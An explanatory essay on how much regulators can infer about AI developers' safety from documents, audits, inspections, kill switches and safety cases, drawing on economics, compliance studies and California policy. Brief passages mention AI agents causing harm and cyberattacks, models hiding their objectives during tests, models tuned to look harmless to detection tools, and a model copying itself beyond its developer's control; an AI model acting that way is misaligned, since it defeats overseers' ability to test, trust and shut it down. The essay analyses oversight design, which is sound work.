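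| What the official learns | Share of safe companies | Share of unsafe companies | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a written policy | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| It has no written policy | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| It passes the audit | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| It fails the audit | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

An official would learn far more from the absence of an incident policy than from its presence. Inspectors are therefore right to worry when a company has none, but finding one isn't enough reason to relax.

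The official's starting opinion matters too. If only one developer in ten were safe, the odds of safety before the audit would be 1/9, and passing the same audit would raise the probability to just 33 per cent.

These figures are invented, and real companies are not simply safe or unsafe, but an official can still ask how easily an unsafe company could have produced the document. American courts treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable, so the policy and the audit would both be relevant. SB 813's statement that an audit is relevant therefore leaves a judge to work out whether that audit is weak evidence, like the policy, or much stronger.

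### Why a second document may add little

Suppose the developer also submits a favourable report from a second auditor. If that auditor ran separate tests and its errors were independent of the first auditor's, the official could multiply the two ratios. The odds would become 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, or a probability of 95 per cent.

But perhaps the second auditor only read the first auditor's file. Nearly every company that passed the audit would then pass the review, say 99 per cent of the safe ones and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones:

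4.5 × 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 4.7

The probability of safety rises from 81.8 to 82.4 per cent, and the official has two signatures but hardly any new information.

A developer's system card, risk assessment, compliance statement and audit report may all rest on one set of tests. If those tests left out long conversations, all four documents will have the same gap. An official should therefore find out where the evidence in each document came from. A network log or an employee's complaint may be more useful than three more reports, because it could reveal something the tests could not.

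### Documents that unsafe companies cannot afford

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree could tell employers something about a worker's ability even if the course taught nothing useful. It was enough that less able people found the degree harder to get. The same reasoning applies to a safety certificate. If G is what a company gains from having the certificate, the certificate separates safe companies from unsafe ones when:

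cost to a safe company < G < cost to an unsafe company

Suppose a certificate brings in $1 million of extra business. A developer that already records its tests and fixes the faults they reveal would spend $300,000 preparing for the audit. A developer with no records and many faults would have to spend $2 million. Because of this difference in cost, only the careful developer will apply, so customers can learn something from the certificate. A written policy that costs either company $20,000 would not separate them, because both would write one. Charging everyone $5 million would not separate them either, because neither would pay.

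The careless developer might also cheat. Suppose it can fake the records for $100,000, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and fined $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Its expected cost is:

$100,000 + 0.10 × $1 million = $200,000

Cheating is still worthwhile. Deterring it would take a fine above $9 million or a chance of detection above 90 per cent.

A larger reward can make the certificate less informative. If the certificate also shielded companies from lawsuits, it might be worth $3 million, and the careless developer would then spend $2 million to get it. The certificate would no longer distinguish between the companies. The public would still be safer if the money went on fixing faults, but if it went on consultants who tidy up the records, the public would be no safer and officials would trust a certificate they should ignore.

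### Proxy compliance

An honest company's documents can also fail to reflect how safe its systems are. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to another business. The vendor decides how open the system will be to checking and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer requires a minimum level of openness, which might include standard documentation, and decides after the purchase how closely to monitor the system. The vendor pays a penalty for harm only if someone finds usable evidence.

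In the model, the vendor provides exactly the openness the customer insists on, because any more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. If independent checks are weak, it also does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this combination proxy compliance. The amount of harm prevention, e, depends on how exposed the vendor is to penalties:

e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

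λF is the size of the penalty, and k measures how quickly prevention becomes expensive. H is the vendor's exposure through its own documentation and the customer's monitoring, while Δ is its exposure through independent audits that it can't control.

In the worked example, the system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. When switching to another vendor is very costly and there are no independent audits, the vendor lowers the chance to 37 per cent. If switching is cheaper, the customer has more reason to monitor the vendor because it can act on what it finds, and the chance falls to 27 per cent. With strong independent audits as well, it falls to zero. Under the model's equations, however, audits alone could reduce the chance to zero, however costly switching was, if they raised Δ to about 0.42. The example is illustrative, so it cannot show how much real audits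 would help.

The model also leaves out hidden information, since everyone in it knows how risky the system is and the customer can see how much the vendor has done about it. It therefore explains why a company might stop at the visible minimum, but it doesn't show whether a document can reveal hidden differences between companies. Still, every vendor that makes a sale in the model meets the minimum, so meeting it seems to have a likelihood ratio of 1.

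Burnat and Davidson find that incident reporting and liability for actual harm would also make the vendor do more. A reporting rule helps little if it covers few incidents or if nobody follows up on the reports. They warn that audits can also become proxy compliance when auditors and companies share an interest in looking rigorous.

### What happens when AI writes the documents?

Until recently, a company needed skilled staff to write a convincing risk assessment. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that AI will drive the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. His main example is the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation, data summaries and user instructions, all of which language models can draft. He also cites reports that Meta would automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. However, Ohm counts only paperwork and the judgement that goes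 into it as compliance costs, and excludes the cost of changing a company's behaviour or the design of its systems, so his argument gives no reason to think that making a model safe will become cheap.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a LawAI working paper, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, monitor for incidents and correspond with regulators. But they think some requirements will remain expensive, such as guarding a data centre, having people try to provoke a model into misbehaving, or waiting six months before releasing it.

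Making safety documents easier to produce would relieve small companies of a burden, but it could also make the documents less informative. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of unsafe companies could not produce an incident policy, perhaps because nobody had the time or knowledge to write one. If AI lets 95 per cent of unsafe companies produce one, the same share as among safe companies, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the official learns nothing from seeing the policy. This is an inference from the signalling condition. Neither paper measures how much officials learn from documents or whether that has changed.

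A cheap test can be very informative if unsafe companies rarely pass it. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a law on models that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only once an automated tool could identify those models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent. If both rates were 1 per cent, 99 per cent of harmless models and 1 per cent of dangerous ones would receive a clean result. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 99, which would raise the probability that a model is harmless in this respect from 50 to 99 per cent.

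However, the error rates are conditions in a hypothetical statute, not results of a real test. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that someone could use such a tool to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. A developer under pressure might instead train its model to look harmless to the tool, and the error rates measured beforehand would then no longer apply.

They suggest that companies which properly use an approved compliance tool might receive fewer inspections or a rebuttable presumption that they complied. A statute could even treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose this protection, and regulators would first have to be confident that the tool achieved the intended safety results in real use. That last condition is essential because the law would otherwise reward companies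 merely for installing software. Even then, conclusive protection seems unwise because an injured person could not argue that the tool had missed the danger.

Regulators can use AI too. A program could compare a developer's promises with its test logs and find discrepancies that a small agency would never have time to look for. Some requirements will also be hard to automate, such as the board scrutiny and consultation with users or the public that Ohm mentions, which by definition involve people interacting. An official may learn more from a board's questions and what the company did about them than from a report that software could have written, although boards can also fail to ask questions.

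### Asking how a process worked

Krieger and colleagues advise judges to examine the quality of an employer's procedures before drawing any conclusion from them, and to let employees obtain the evidence they need to challenge those procedures. They want employees' lawyers to ask how the employer has applied a procedure in other cases and with what effect, whether its design could control subtle bias, and whether anyone has shown that it advances equality.

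A good answer to such a question has a higher likelihood ratio than a policy because it is harder to produce. Almost any employer can show a judge a grievance procedure. But suppose 60 per cent of fair employers and 10 per cent of unfair ones could point to a discrimination complaint that led them to reverse a manager's decision. The ratio would be 6, enough to raise the probability that an employer is fair from 50 to 86 per cent. A regulator could ask an AI developer when a test result last delayed a release, then check the answer against emails and release records. A company with no example may still be safe, since it may be new or have had no bad results.

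Asking such questions takes time, and judges depend on lawyers to raise them. Krieger and colleagues therefore also say that government agencies should not urge employers to adopt formal policies without using tangible measures to check what the policies achieve.

American prosecutors ask similar questions when deciding how much credit a company should get for its compliance programme after an offence. The US Department of Justice first issued guidance on this, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, in 2017. Prosecutors ask whether the programme was well designed, whether it had enough resources and authority, and whether it worked in practice. To answer the last question, they look at how the company discovered the misconduct, whether it investigated the causes and what it changed afterwards. Under the guidance, an offence does not prove that the programme was bad, because even a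 good one will sometimes fail.

This test should make it hard for companies to earn credit with paperwork alone. But prosecutors have wide discretion and seldom publish their reasoning, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly they apply the test. Sentencing courts rarely give such credit. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received a lower culpability score for an effective compliance programme. Those figures leave out companies that prosecutors chose not to charge, perhaps because their programmes were better.

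### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

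The two-year experiment began in 2009 and covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the regulator assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory's emissions were within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

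These figures allow a rough estimate of how the likelihood ratio changed. Out of every 100 factories under the old system, 93 passed although only 41 met the limit. If all 41 passed, so did 52 of the 59 that broke it:

old ratio = (41 / 41) / (52 / 59) ≈ 1.1

An 80 per cent cut in false passes would reduce the 52 to about ten:

new ratio = (41 / 41) / (10 / 59) ≈ 6

The probability that a factory with a favourable report really met the limit would rise from 44 to about 80 per cent. This calculation is approximate, partly because the 80 per cent figure covers several pollutants.

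The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors and how much from checking their work or paying them for accuracy. It also concerned emissions, which a second engineer could remeasure. But if an AI auditor wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden objective, repeating the test may repeat the mistake.

### Inspections chosen at random

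Government inspectors can collect evidence that the company did not write or pay for. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

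Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and injury costs fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove companies out of business. The agency had chosen which workplaces to inspect at random, so careful employers should have been about equally common in both groups. The size of the effect is less certain, as the true fall in the injury rate could plausibly have been from 2 to 18 per cent.

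The study measured whether inspections made workplaces safer, not how well inspectors could tell safe workplaces from unsafe ones. But an inspector who can order repairs and impose fines need not rely on the company's description of itself. An employer that might be inspected also has more reason to make its written procedures match its practice.

More inspections do not always help. Duflo and her colleagues also worked with the Gujarat regulator to double the inspection rate at a random set of factories, but they reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance rose only slightly. They thought the extra inspections were poorly targeted, because the regulator had been better than chance at finding the extreme polluters it was willing to punish when it chose which factories to inspect. There are few enough leading AI developers for a regulator to inspect them all, but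 it could still vary when it visits and which tests it repeats, so that companies can't prepare only for what they expect.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, after the summer's disclosures about AI agents. It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. One proposal for them to consider was requiring large developers to have independent verification organizations work on site and carry out periodic audits and evaluations.

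An evaluator inside the company could see tests that went badly and ask the engineers who ran them what happened. That should raise the likelihood ratio, because a company can prepare for a visit, as PIP did, more easily than it can stage a good impression for months. But access may not be enough. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and did not prevent it. The evaluator would also need the expertise to recognise such a warning and a right to report it outside the company.

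People who share an office for a long time may also become reluctant to criticise each other. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the full-time inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants can stay at one site. These inspectors are government employees, while California's evaluators would probably belong to private organisations that want more work from developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies.

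The agencies' November report recommends licensing the auditors and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or lack expertise. It also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, which would adopt part of the Gujarat arrangement. The CalMatters summary does not mention that arrangement's other main feature, having someone repeat a sample of the auditor's measurements.

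### A safety case before training continues

Some researchers want developers to make a safety case before training a more capable model, not only before releasing it. Agents caused harm during training and testing in 2026, so a document written for release would sometimes have come too late. Under a strict version, training would pause at agreed points until a reviewer accepted the developer's case for continuing.

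*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, describes four arguments a developer could make for a model's safety: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

These arguments differ in how well a reviewer could test them. For the argument about controls, the reviewer can assume the worst about the model and hire skilled people to try to get past the controls. Weak controls have a good chance of failing that test, so passing it is some evidence that the controls work. An argument that the model is trustworthy is harder to judge, because a model may hide its objectives during tests. Relying on AI advisers raises the same problem again, because someone would have to show that the advisers were trustworthy and competent.

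A pause in training can also make the safety case a better signal of how careful a developer is. A day without training costs careful and careless developers about the same, but the careful one should have its evidence ready and be able to resume sooner. That advantage disappears if the reviewer accepts every case, because the careless developer can then resume just as soon. Britain's offshore regulator showed that determined reviewers can get companies to make real changes.

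But an oil platform's design exists before the platform operates, whereas developers writing a safety case for the next stage of training have to predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Evidence from earlier versions may be a poor guide if an ability appears suddenly. The reviewer could require frequent checkpoints so that developers have to predict less in each case, but this would cause more delay.

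### What the California order would change

Newsom's order did not impose any of these requirements on developers. Besides embedded evaluators, it asked for advice on three changes to the law:

- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing independent checks that it works
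- a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report, covering cases in which a company loses control of a model

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included both a kill switch and outside safety audits. Newsom's order also brought forward the work of approving auditors under SB 813, and the state must now publish its approval criteria by 1 May 2027.

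Verifying a framework would help most with false or outdated statements. It would not necessarily help with a framework that is accurate but weak, such as one that covers only entirely new pathogens. The order described verification under standards that an independent verification organization had judged adequate, so a private auditor could have influenced how strict its own audits would be. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which summarises the November recommendations, says the state should set the baseline standards instead. It also calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These changes would let an official reject a weak framework if the state's standards are strict enough to exclude it.

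A working kill switch is easier to demonstrate than general safety. An evaluator can order a shutdown without notice and measure how long it takes, and a company that has documented a switch but not built one will fail. The evaluator would still learn little about whether managers would use the switch when doing so might cost them millions. The recommendations address this by letting state officials order an emergency shutdown. A drill also cannot show what would happen if a model had already copied itself to computers outside the company's control.

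The report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting contractors and former employees who act as whistleblowers. Incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts can provide evidence from outside a developer's safety documents, so they may be more useful to an official than another audit of those documents.

Some recommendations don't rely on inferring safety from a process. For example, the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI by capping the computing power used for this work. Officials could enforce the cap by measuring that computing power, regardless of the quality of the company's policies. They would still have to decide where to set the cap, and they would need reliable records of how each developer used its computers.

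None of this was law in early December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Wiblin supports the recommendations and notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Separately, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks carried out by its agents. Burnat and Davidson's model suggests that liability for actual harm gives developers a reason to prevent it even when their documents are in order.

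### What stronger evidence costs

A test that catches more unsafe developers usually rejects more safe ones too. Suppose there are 50 safe and 50 unsafe developers. The audit in the first example would reject five safe developers and pass ten unsafe ones. A stricter version might pass 70 per cent of safe developers and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 14, so a developer that passed would have a 93 per cent probability of being safe, but 15 safe developers would fail. Whether the stricter audit is worthwhile depends on the harm at stake. It makes more sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic than for one that sorts job applications.

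Evaluators also need access to models and facilities, which gives thieves and spies more people to target. Money is another constraint. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. Nuclear power has especially strict demands for documented quality, which by another estimate account for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. A large AI developer could probably afford to meet similar demands, but a small one might not be able to.

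California's recommendations would place a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing. Developers could not avoid a compulsory audit, but the surcharge would give them another reason to ask for a short one.

### The defence of process

New-governance scholars think regulators should help organisations find and fix their own problems instead of only punishing violations. Susan Sturm argued in 2001 that courts should set out general norms of workplace equality and reward employers for developing their own ways to meet them, such as training and internal reporting channels. Orly Lobel made a similar proposal in 2004. A good reason for this approach is that subtle discrimination can come from many small decisions that no judge will see, and people inside the company are better placed to find those decisions.

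Krieger and colleagues reply that this approach requires courts to distinguish working procedures from cosmetic ones, which their study suggests judges often fail to do. New governance also tends to combine broad norms with professional intermediaries, often where outcomes are hard to measure, and *Let's Talk* identifies these as the conditions that encourage symbolic compliance. These objections are strongest where a procedure earns a company legal protection and matter less where the law requires the procedure but gives no credit for having it.

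Vague law and a compliance profession do not always lead to merely symbolic compliance. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers and others in the United States and four European countries. They concluded that companies in the United States and Germany had made privacy part of their business decisions more than companies in France and Spain had, where officers focused more on satisfying detailed rules. In the United States, broad legal standards, an active regulator and the threat of bad publicity had given privacy officers influence within their companies.

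However, Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers known as leaders in their field, who are likely to think well of their own work. The researchers did not measure whether customers' data was any safer. PwC gave Facebook's privacy programme favourable assessments under the same American regulator, so an influential privacy profession is not enough.

The case for judging developers by their process is stronger for rare catastrophes. A regulator cannot wait to see which AI developers cause an epidemic before deciding whose precautions were good enough. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027. Many experts expect this to take much longer, but if he is even roughly right, officials will have to judge developers' precautions with very little experience of how well they work.

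This is a good reason to require careful planning, but not to trust every plan. A law that makes all developers look for hazards may make the whole industry safer, and so make any one developer more likely to be safe even before an official reads its plan. But once every developer must have a plan, having one no longer distinguishes a developer from the others. An official can support the law for its effect on the industry and still hold that compliance alone doesn't entitle a company to lighter inspection.

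Officials can also test parts of a process before anything goes wrong, rather than trusting the paperwork or waiting for a disaster. Of the two companies with the same incident procedure, one sent its alerts to an engineer and the other to an abandoned mailbox. A regulator could send each company a harmless test alert and check whether anyone suspends the account within the hour.
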